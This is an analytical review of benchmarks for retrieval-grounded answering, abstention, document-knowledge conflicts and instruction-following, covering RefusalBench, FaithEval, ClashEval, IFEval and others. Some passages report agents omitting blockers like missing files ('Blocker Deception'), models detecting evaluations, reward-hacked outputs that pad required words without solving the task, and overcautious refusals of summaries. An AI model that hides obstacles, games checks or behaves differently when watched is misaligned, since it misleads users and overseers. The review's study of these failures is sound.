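| Wrong level of detail | 94% | 8% | 47% | 3% |
| Request for opinion | 91% | 50% | 67% | 26% |
| All unanswerable items | 86% | 53% | 65% | 37% |

With one document, the models abstained 86% of the time when they should have. Their refusal accuracy was much lower, mostly because they gave the wrong code. They did worse at abstaining on ambiguous items, answering half of them, apparently by settling on one meaning.

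Giving the models several documents caused a more serious failure. They answered 35% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 14% when given one document. Claude Sonnet 4 followed this pattern, failing to abstain in about 11% of the cases where it should have with one document and, by a calculation from the paper's figures, in nearly half with several.

Missed abstentions rose most for items with the wrong level of detail, from 6% to 53%, and almost as much for those with missing information, from 11% to 57%. For missing information, one possible reason is that ten passages contain more plausible substitutes for the missing fact, like Dana Whitlock in the Marlow notice. Another is that GaRAGe questions need long answers, so a model can write a useful partial answer without the missing fact, which the benchmark would count as a missed abstention. The two versions also use different questions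 and differently worded prompts, so the number of documents may not account for the whole difference. The mix of defects doesn't explain the difference, because if the version with several documents had the same mix as the other, its average refusal accuracy would be even lower, at about 32%.

Models overused "missing information" as a reason for not answering. When given one document, they gave this reason for 82% of the items with the wrong level of detail, 40% of those with a false premise and 36% of the requests for opinion. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign of shallow understanding. The reason matters to users, who would look for another document if information were missing but rephrase the question if it were ambiguous.

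The expected codes for the wrong level of detail, however, are doubtful. One item in the catalogue asks for the amino acid sequence of a protein in lions, and the passage says only that the lion is a large mammal. The expected answer is the code for the wrong level of detail. But under the prompt, "missing information" is reserved for a fact that is "entirely absent", which describes this case well. The ranking of codes favours the expected one only if "large mammal" counts as relevant information on the wrong scale.

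The worked example at the front of the paper has a similar problem. The question is when "the company" took control of India. According to the passage, the East India Company gained a foothold in 1611, and the Dutch East India Company set up posts in the same period. The expected answer is the code for ambiguity, but a reader could equally say that the passage gives no date for anyone taking control, since a foothold is much less than control.

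The quality checks do little to settle these disputes. The four checking models saw the intended code before they approved an item, and the human reviewer saw the intended defect. Accepting a suggested label is easier than arriving at it independently. A better check would be to have several people choose a code without seeing the intended one. If they also chose "missing information" for the lion, the 8% in the table would reflect a problem with the codes more than with the models.

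The codes also make RefusalBench a test of instruction-following. To get full marks, a model has to detect the defect, identify it, apply the ranking and then write the code. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, had to classify each reply either as an attempt to answer or under one of the codes. Its instructions had no category for abstaining in plain words, such as "The passage does not say", although they allowed extra text around a code.

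This makes the results for weaker models hard to interpret. Among Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the versions with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Refusal accuracy alone doesn't show whether the larger models were poor at noticing defects or noticed them but handled the codes badly.

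Muhamed and colleagues also repeated the one-document test and asked the models for a confidence level. Each model chose the highest level, 90–100%, for between 73% and 99% of its replies. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4, the best calibrated, was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 40.6%. An abstention counts as correct only if the model also gives the right code for its reason, so some of this overconfidence may be about the reason for abstaining rather than the decision to abstain.

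### When a passage is enough

A simpler approach is to ask only whether the documents contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study from Google, used language models to make this judgement. In one of its prompts, the model sees the documents and the question and decides whether the answer can be inferred from them. It does not see the reference answer. (The printed prompt has the descriptions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

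The study sorts replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, which it calls hallucinations. Combining these three categories with the judgement about the documents gives six possible results. The Marlow notice can illustrate all of them.

| | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient:** who will lead the company in the interim? | Dana Whitlock | Needless | Any other name |
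| **Insufficient:** what is the retiring chief executive's name? | Ruth Calloway | Correct | Dana Whitlock |

In retrieval-augmented generation, checking whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question separates the retriever's failures from the model's. If the passages were insufficient and the model guessed wrongly, both failed. A correct answer from insufficient passages needs separate attention because the model must have used its memory or been lucky, yet plain accuracy would count it as a success of the whole system.

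Sufficiency is easier to judge than the six codes, since the lion passage is insufficient whatever one calls the defect. But it doesn't settle how to treat false or conflicting information. A passage with a false date is sufficient in this sense, because a reader can infer an answer from it. When an archive gives 1918 and a history book gives 1919, a reader can infer two answers. The correct response in RefusalBench is to abstain in that case, but to answer "Paris" when a blog contradicts official records. The two cases differ in how far the reader trusts each source, which sufficiency does not take into account.

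### Staying within a sound document

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses documents that do contain what the user needs and checks whether a long answer relies only on them. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, counts 1,719 examples on subjects such as medicine, law, finance and retail. Google published 860 of them and kept 859 private so developers cannot train on the whole test. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) long, or very roughly 24,000 English words.

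Human writers composed the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks. According to Cheng and colleagues, the writers were told to avoid anything that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. These limits keep the focus on whether the model reports the document accurately. They also make the test easier than much professional work, where a user may want conclusions that the document does not state.

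Every request in FACTS Grounding can be met from its document, so abstaining is never correct and the benchmark does not test whether a model recognises an unanswerable question. It penalises unsupported additions, and presumably abstentions too, because its first check disqualifies replies that do not fulfil the request. GPT-4o's excessive caution on RefusalBench would lower its score here, while a habit of guessing when the document has a gap might go undetected.

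*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* combines the verdicts of several judge models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose the wording of the judges' instructions by testing it on a separate set of examples. According to the 2025 review, Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early version of the public ranking with 83.6%.

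Cheng and colleagues introduced the second version in December 2025, with the same requests but updated judges. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on it. Since the requests did not change, the lower score is more likely due to stricter judges than to a decline in the models, though only testing the same model under both sets of judges would settle it. Either way, scores from the two versions don't belong in one ranking.

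### When an agent's file is missing

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a file system. It can face the same problem as a model with a defective document. For example, a file the task depends on may not exist, and the agent has to decide what to tell the user.

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, OpenAI tested whether the models mentioned obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to do so more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same as it on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

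OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already included a test called "Broken Search Tool" in its section on deceptive interactions with users. "Deception" describes the effect on the user well, but an omission alone does not show whether the model hid the obstacle or simply left it out of its summary.

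For an agent, the right response is often more complicated than answering or abstaining. If one of twelve monthly sales files is missing, a good agent might total the other eleven and say that the figure is incomplete. Stopping at once would waste useful work, and giving the total without the warning would mislead the user. RefusalBench's prompt rules out the good response because it allows only a complete answer or a code alone. An unreported omission is also harder for a user to catch than a wrong answer about a short passage, because the user may have to go through the files that the agent was supposed to read.

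Tests may also understate how often this happens in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A model that detects a test might report obstacles more carefully there than in real work. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, but developers who use the models in their own software may have to write similar instructions.

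## When the document contradicts the model's knowledge

A document can be complete and clear and still conflict with what a model learned in training. Suppose a model was trained on text that often named Ruth Calloway as chief executive of Marlow Instruments, and is then given a newer notice that names Dana Whitlock. If the model answers "Ruth Calloway", it has ignored the notice and given an outdated name. The opposite error is to pass a document's mistake on to the user without comment, for example by repeating a founding year misprinted as 1897 when the model had learned that it was 1987.

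A model could avoid the first error by always copying the document and the second by always ignoring it, so a test needs a rule for when the model should follow the document. The two best-known tests in this area use different rules.

### FaithEval: three kinds of flawed context

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep to the text they receive. It has about 4,900 problems in three groups.

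| Context | Problems | How the researchers made it | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | A language model edits a passage to remove the evidence for the answer | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | A language model rewrites a passage to support a different answer, and the context includes both versions | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | about 1,000 | A language model writes a passage with invented evidence for a false answer | The false answer |

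The unanswerable and inconsistent passages come from ten existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. In one unanswerable problem, the question is whether more commuters in Dallas used car pools or public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. In one inconsistent problem, two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The counterfactual group uses schoolchildren's multiple-choice science questions that originally had no passages.

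A second language model then checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. For the inconsistent group, three paid workers also judged every problem, and the majority decided whether to keep it. Workers checked the unanswerable group in a similar way and agreed more than 98% of the time. The counterfactual group got a simpler check of whether every word of the intended answer appeared in the passage. A passage could pass this check without supporting the answer. But people who read a sample of these passages gave the intended answer 95% of the time, so few of the problems are likely to be flawed.

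Every prompt included an instruction to give the exact answer using only the context. For the first two groups, an extra sentence specified when to write "unknown" or "conflict". A reply counted as correct if it mentioned the expected answer. Accepting other phrases with the same meaning changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on unanswerable contexts by less than one point.

The 18 models were all available by September 2024, so these scores describe older models. Every model scored at least 13.6 percentage points lower on unanswerable contexts than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 76.8% to 7.4%. On inconsistent contexts, the GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage. When a passage argued for a false answer, GPT-4o gave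 that answer only 47.5% of the time.

Models scored low on inconsistent contexts because they failed to detect that two passages disagreed, not because the rewritten passages were badly written. When given only one passage, most models answered at least as accurately from the rewritten version as from the original. Cohere's Command R, for example, answered 88% of questions correctly from the rewritten passages and 81% from the originals.

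Adding the "conflict" sentence to the prompt also lowered accuracy on normal passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Ming and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with what the user seems to expect. It also resembles needless abstention, since a model warned about conflicts will sometimes report one that isn't there.

Asking models to explain their reasoning raised scores on unanswerable and inconsistent contexts, though the best model scored only 71.8% on the unanswerable ones. I don't put much weight on this gain, because the prompt asked for a brief answer before the reasoning.

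 The reasoning therefore came too late to shape the answer, while a longer reply had more chances to mention the expected word.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family on unanswerable contexts. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 10.3 points higher than the small version. Across families, size did not reliably predict performance, and Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

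Later evaluations differ in how much of FaithEval they use. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, includes all three groups. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses only the unanswerable and inconsistent groups, and links them to legal work, where case materials may be incomplete or contradictory. The answers in these two groups are also the least debatable. The inconsistent group tests much the same skill as RefusalBench's contradiction category, whereas the counterfactual group requires a model to state something false.

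FaithEval's contradictions are artificial, since one passage is an edited copy of the other. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) instead uses 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs per question, and 57.2% of the questions have explicit contradictions in their sources. The model has to group the competing answers, cover all of them and give the reasons behind each. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than the single word "conflict". GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, fell well short of this.

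### ClashEval: how wrong the document is and how sure the model is

The false passages in FaithEval all contradict well-known facts. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error and the strength of the model's own belief. They collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that gives the right answer. They first asked each question without the passage to see what the model would answer from memory. Then they asked it again with the original passage and with the answer in the passage altered.

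For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the correct number by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They made three versions of each name and place, with a slight, a significant or a comical change, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

The table covers the cases where exactly one source was right. The first two columns of figures do not add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer.

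| Model | Memory right, document wrong: kept memory | Memory right, document wrong: repeated document | Document right, memory wrong: used document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

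In ClashEval, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's false one 60.8% of the time, which the test counts as a failure. FaithEval counts following the false passage as correct, and GPT-4o did so 47.5% of the time. FaithEval's prompt was stricter about using only the context, yet GPT-4o followed false passages less often there, probably because it was much surer of FaithEval's school science than of ClashEval's obscure dates and doses.

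Models were less likely to repeat an error in a passage the further it was from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. When the passage gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When the passage gave 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, as it had from memory. Readers are therefore least likely to notice the errors that models repeat most readily.

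Some replies match neither the model's memory nor the document. Asked from memory for a tennis player's doubles partner, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Tatiana Poutchek". When given an altered passage that named the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it replied "Sandy Gumulya", which was correct. It may have worked out the real name from the joke version, or the passage may have had other clues.

Wu and colleagues measured the model's prior confidence as the average probability it gave the tokens of its answer from memory. In all six subjects, the model relied less on the passage when its confidence was higher. Each 10-point rise in that probability came with a drop in the rate of following the passage of 4.5 points in the subject with the strongest effect and about 1 point in the weakest. The document's style also matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in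 Large Language Models*, found that models accept evidence more readily when it appears in several paraphrases than when the text repeats it or adds details.

The wording of the prompt also affected whether the model followed the passage or its own knowledge. GPT-4 was tested with a strict prompt, which required it to keep to the passage, and a loose one, which allowed it to use its judgement. Under the loose prompt, it followed the passage less often, and its confidence had a larger effect on whether it did.

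These results suggest a simple correction: compare the probability of the answer from memory with that of the answer from the document, and keep the more probable answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. However, the comparison favors the document, because models give very high probabilities to most answers they have just read. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* similarly reports that misleading text often leads models to give wrong answers with confidence. To adjust for these high probabilities, Wu and colleagues ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers from the same source, either memory or document, and accuracy rose to 75.4%. Errors from trusting a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of cases, while errors from rejecting a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

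Adding four related passages to the prompt had a similar mixed effect. GPT-4o repeated the false passage 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. But Claude Opus also used correct passages less often, 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

Wu and colleagues warn that ClashEval has far more false documents than ordinary use would. With correct passages, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1%, and on news questions from 8.8% to 97.1%, so trusting documents is usually a good policy. As a rough estimate from the table, a model that always copied the document would beat Claude Opus, the best model in the test, if the document were right in more than about 86% of its conflicts with the model's knowledge.

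### Telling the model how far to trust the document

A user who knows that a source is shaky can say so in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?*, Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models adjust their replies to the stated certainty of the context. They call this context-certainty obedience. Suppose the prompt gives Marlow's founding year as 1897, with a stated certainty of only 20%. A model with good evidence for 1987 should keep that answer, but it should lean towards 1897 if the prompt puts the certainty at 95%.

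Shayegh and colleagues found that models had trouble recalling their prior knowledge after reading an uncertain context, misinterpreted the stated certainty, and relied too much on complex contexts.

Earlier work had found signs of the first two. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), few models recalled their own scientific and factual knowledge more than 60% of the time when the context contradicted it, even when instructed to rely on it. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) gives an example of misread certainty. ChatGPT had to write a headline for a statement that the speaker had called "probable", and the doubt expressed in the headline depended on whether the statement matched ChatGPT's own knowledge.

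To reduce these errors, Shayegh and colleagues reminded the model of its own earlier answer, recalibrated the stated certainty and simplified the context. Together, these changes cut obedience errors by 25% on average, a useful gain for a method that needs no retraining. However, someone must supply the certainty, and most web pages do not include one.

The phrasing of a request may affect the confidence a model reports as much as the rating it was given. *Resisting Correction* (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model low confidence ratings, averaging 25%. The model reported 25% when the prompt asked for the rating directly, but an average of 65% when the request was a natural question, where its replies had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.036). Surrounding text can weaken other instructions too, as when a pattern in earlier turns of a conversation overrides an explicit request.

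Models may also give a user's warning less weight than the document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found that most relied more on documents' assertions than on users' assertions. Post-training strengthened this preference. Most of the models could not reliably tell helpful from harmful information from either source, although fine-tuning on varied examples of such conflicts improved this considerably.

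### Should a model follow a false document?

Users can have good reasons to want a model to report a document as written. A lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's argument needs the argument, including its mistakes. A document may also be right where the model's knowledge is out of date. But someone who asks a search engine a factual question usually wants the truth. Wu and colleagues mention Google search summaries that included advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved mistaken or satirical pages.

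Much of the dispute goes away once the user specifies which of these they want. For example, a leaflet might say that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level.

| Request | Good reply |
|---|---|
| According to the text, at what temperature does water freeze? | The text says 100 °C. (This is wrong: the true figure is 0 °C.) |
| Is it true that water freezes at 100 °C? | No. It freezes at 0 °C, and the text is wrong. |

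For the first request, "100 °C" alone would be faithful to the leaflet, but the note in brackets protects a reader who might believe that figure. The note is a problem only if the user asks for the exact answer and nothing else, as in FaithEval. If the user attaches the leaflet and asks when water freezes, the request is ambiguous, and the safest reply is the true figure, with a mention that the leaflet gives a different one.

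However, flagging every disagreement between a passage and the model's memory would not work. GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the ClashEval questions correctly from memory, so it would have questioned about half of the correct passages. On FaithEval's science questions, it was right 96.3% of the time, so its objections would nearly always have been justified. The usefulness of a flag therefore depends on how well the model can estimate the reliability of its memory on the subject.

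Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, similarly distinguish requests to report a source from requests for advice. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, the model should intervene whatever the document says. If someone asks for a summary, it should report the claim and may add a separate disclaimer. The researchers tested requests to report a source with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with models' beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. Both documents presented their claim as the conclusion of a large study.

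All 22 model versions reported claims more faithfully when they agreed with them, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, had the largest gap: it was faithful to about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (26.1 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (7.2 points). The gap also appeared when the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary. With one-sentence answers, the 19 versions with downloadable weights had an average gap of 30.6 points on safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias, but only 9.5 points on ordinary facts and mathematics.

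Zahraei and colleagues describe the problem as silent rewriting, which fits some models better than others. On safety topics, one version of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reversed the document's claim without warning 46.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this only 1.3% of the time and refused to write the summary 46.6% of the time, which is unhelpful, though visible to the user. When the documents were 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 replies silently reversed the claim. The most common fault was softening it, for example by writing "claims" where the source had "confirmed". Counting that as unfaithful seems harsh when the reply still makes clear what the post says.

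An explicit instruction to be faithful to the document helped most models, with a median gain of 8.8 points, but 5 of the 15 models given it did worse. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, lost 26.3 points on socially sensitive topics. Without the instruction, it had often reported the document's claim and then added a disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement, which ruled out the disclaimer. It would be better to ask for the claim as written, followed by a separate note on anything that contradicts the model's knowledge.

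## When an instruction governs the form of the answer

A few lines of code can check whether a summary has exactly three bullet points, while judging whether it is faithful to its source takes a careful reader. The most widely used tests of instruction-following rely on code checks like this because they are easy to run and give the same result every time. FireBench applies similar checks to business tasks. But a reply can pass all of these checks without answering the question.

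### IFEval: rules that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain one or more rules. The rules belong to 25 types, such as avoiding commas, writing more than 400 words or putting the entire reply in JSON. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample reply says that John Gamgee built it in London in 1876. The program that checks the reply only counts words, so it would also pass the reply with any other name in it.

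Even simple rules can be awkward to check. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make a plain text comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every reply twice. The strict check uses the reply as written. The loose check uses eight versions, covering every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the reply if any version follows the rule. This prevents an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a reply that exceeds the word limit until the program deletes a line.

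GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 47.0%. The small gaps between the two checks suggest that in most failures the model did break a rule.

### IFBench: unfamiliar rules

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 rule types, learning those rules without getting much better at following new ones. Some developers generated training examples from those same rule types.

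To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of rule and attached them to 300 real user requests that were not in any public dataset. One rule requires the reply to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on this test, called IFBench.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3% on its results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of 294 prompts five times and applies the loose check.

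On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, "due to saturation". It said that the test no longer separated the leading models well enough, though it still runs IFBench on new releases. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, had written in an article that the test had not saturated. Ai2 reported scores of 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 75.9% for GPT-5.5, and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models.

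The scores span almost 30 points, a wider spread than is usual for a saturated test, but the best score has risen by only 0.4 points since May, or about one prompt in 294. The ranking also fits poorly with general ability, since Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the Intelligence Index at the time. One explanation, given in Ai2's article, is that most developers put more training effort into coding and tool use than into following detailed instructions.

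### Obeying the rules and losing the task

Developers can train a model directly on such rules by using the checking program to set the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with a version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

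One of their examples shows how training of this kind can go wrong. The user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The model repeats the required words in bold over and over and doesn't attempt the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that scored the quality of each reply. A reply that had earned a reward for following its rules gained an extra point if its quality score was above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. Helpfulness recovered to 31.6, and the IFEval score was still 86.1%. But the IFBench score fell back to 30%, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar rules, so the researchers understate the loss in instruction-following when they call it slight.

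### KCIF: one operation on a known answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested question-answering and instruction-following together. It took multiple-choice questions from five existing benchmarks and added one instruction about what to do with the answer, such as writing it backwards or adding one to it if it is a number. Each item has only one expected reply, so a program can still mark it.

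For example, suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. The instruction is to write the correct answer in alternating capital and small letters, starting with a capital. The expected reply is "CaNbErRa".

| Reply | What went wrong | Label under KCIF's rules |
|---|---|---|
| SyDnEy | The fact is wrong, but the model applied the instruction | Knowledge error |
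| Canberra | The fact is right, but the model ignored the instruction | Instruction error |
| CaNbErA | The fact is right, but the model lost a letter while applying the instruction | Unclassified |
| Sydney | The fact is wrong, and the model ignored the instruction | Both |

KCIF has no separate label for a right answer that the model damages while rewriting it. Its program classifies some slips that the researchers anticipated, such as starting with a small letter, as instruction errors. It can label about 80% of errors. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the rest are probably more severe failures to follow instructions, but that description seems too strong for an answer like "CaNbErA", which is nearly right.

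The next table shows each model's score when it only had to give the letter of the correct option, and its average score across five groups of added instructions.

| Model | Letter only | Average drop, in points | Drop as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 29 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 30 | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 34 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 41 | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 38 | 82% |
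| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 33 | 91% |

(For Llama 3.1 405B, the paper prints an average drop of 34 points, or 41%, but its figures for the five groups average 41 points.)

Murthy and colleagues put the drop at 40–50% for the large models of the time and sometimes more than 80% for small ones. The largest models made many instruction errors but few knowledge errors, so missing knowledge explains little of their drop.

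Part of the drop is probably due to spelling. A single token often covers several letters, so reversing a word is harder for a model than it looks. But this can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4o also lost 32 points when told to add one to a numerical answer.

Asking for the text of the correct option instead of its letter lowered scores by about 20% on average, although GPT-4o lost only 4 points. Some models kept giving letters, and others wrote out their reasoning but never reached a final answer.

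Models also scored lower when given instructions that should not have changed their answers. For example, "add one if the answer is a number" has no effect when the correct answer is a word. The largest models scored 10–15% lower with most instructions of this kind. They scored about 35% lower when told to reverse a numerical answer or change its case, although there was often nothing to change.

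### Twenty prompts for 256 models

The models in KCIF date from 2024. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) ran a much shorter test on a wider range of models. On 14 October 2025, they sent 20 prompts to 256 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. The models passed 43.7% of the tests overall.

| Type of instruction | Pass rate |
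|---|---|
| Editing strings of letters | 12.0% |
| Mathematics | 44.9% |
| Processing data | 45.5% |
| Converting formats | 57.8% |
| Obeying a constraint | 66.9% |

In the hardest test, models had to take "ARTIFIC4AL INTE11IGENCE", remove the vowels and spaces, reverse the result, put a hyphen after every three characters and change it to lower case. Only 2.7% of models produced the correct answer, "cng-11t-nl4-cft-r". In another test, 7.8% could reverse the first five letters of "Richard", put them in brackets and add ":OK".

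Young and colleagues conclude that simple text edits are harder for models than complex mathematics, but their prompts don't support this. The prompt for "Prime After 10000", a test that 66.4% of models passed, includes the number to output, 10007, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. Twelve of the 20 prompts contain the whole expected reply.

Some results also raise doubts about the marking. Only 12.5% of models passed a very easy arithmetic test, which required adding up each diagonal of a three-by-three grid and subtracting one total from the other. The paper also gives one JSON test a pass rate of 5.5% in one place and 14.8% in another. The poor results on letter-by-letter edits are consistent with KCIF's results, but the exact percentages should be given little weight.

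### When earlier turns contradict the instruction

In the results above, the instruction came in the same message as the task, though IFBench also has a version in which the rule arrives in a later message. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies can also conflict with what the user asked for. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how much such a conflict matters.

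Each conversation starts with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" each time. They ask a new question and see whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern. They repeat this with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

Five of the instructions required a fixed phrase, such as "USA". Eight others required a longer task, such as translating each question into Russian after turns that show French translations. The table gives the results for nine of the 13 models. The crossover is the smallest number of contrary turns at which a model followed the instruction at most half the time.

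| Model | Fixed phrase: followed instruction | Crossover | Task: followed instruction | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
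| Hermes 4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed phrases, four of these models abandoned the instruction at least half the time after a single contrary turn. (Another table in the paper lists GPT-5.2 at 17%, with a crossover of 2.) The two Llama models followed the instruction far longer than the rest, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why.

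IFBench scores did not predict these results for fixed phrases. For the longer tasks, the correlation was 0.55, just short of statistical significance with so few models. A developer who needs a model to follow an instruction throughout a long conversation would have to test that separately.

A follow-up with three models tried to determine whether models were more reliable on the longer tasks because their answers varied in wording or because they had to pay attention to the question. When the models had to read each question and classify it in one word, they did about as badly as with fixed phrases. When they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about something like a random animal, they did at least as well as on the longer tasks. Varied wording therefore seems to help models follow the instruction more than attention to the question does. If so, software that collects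 short, repetitive replies, like the single JSON field in the Marlow item, may be more prone to this problem than ordinary chat.

Some models' compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed the opposite instructions only 6% of the time.

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with reasoning, and it helped both. GPT-5.2 followed fixed-phrase instructions 64% of the time and task instructions 92% of the time, and it never reached a crossover. Hermes 4's rate on fixed-phrase instructions rose from 2% to 68%. But in one case, Hermes 4 reasoned that every answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU".

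In another case, after the user had received 43 turns of French translations without complaining, the model inferred that the user had probably meant French all along. This counts as a failure, but the guess was plausible, so the experiment partly measures how a model interprets the lack of complaint.

### Whether models can tell that they have broken an instruction

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. On fixed phrases, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average, but always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of cases but followed it in 93.1%.

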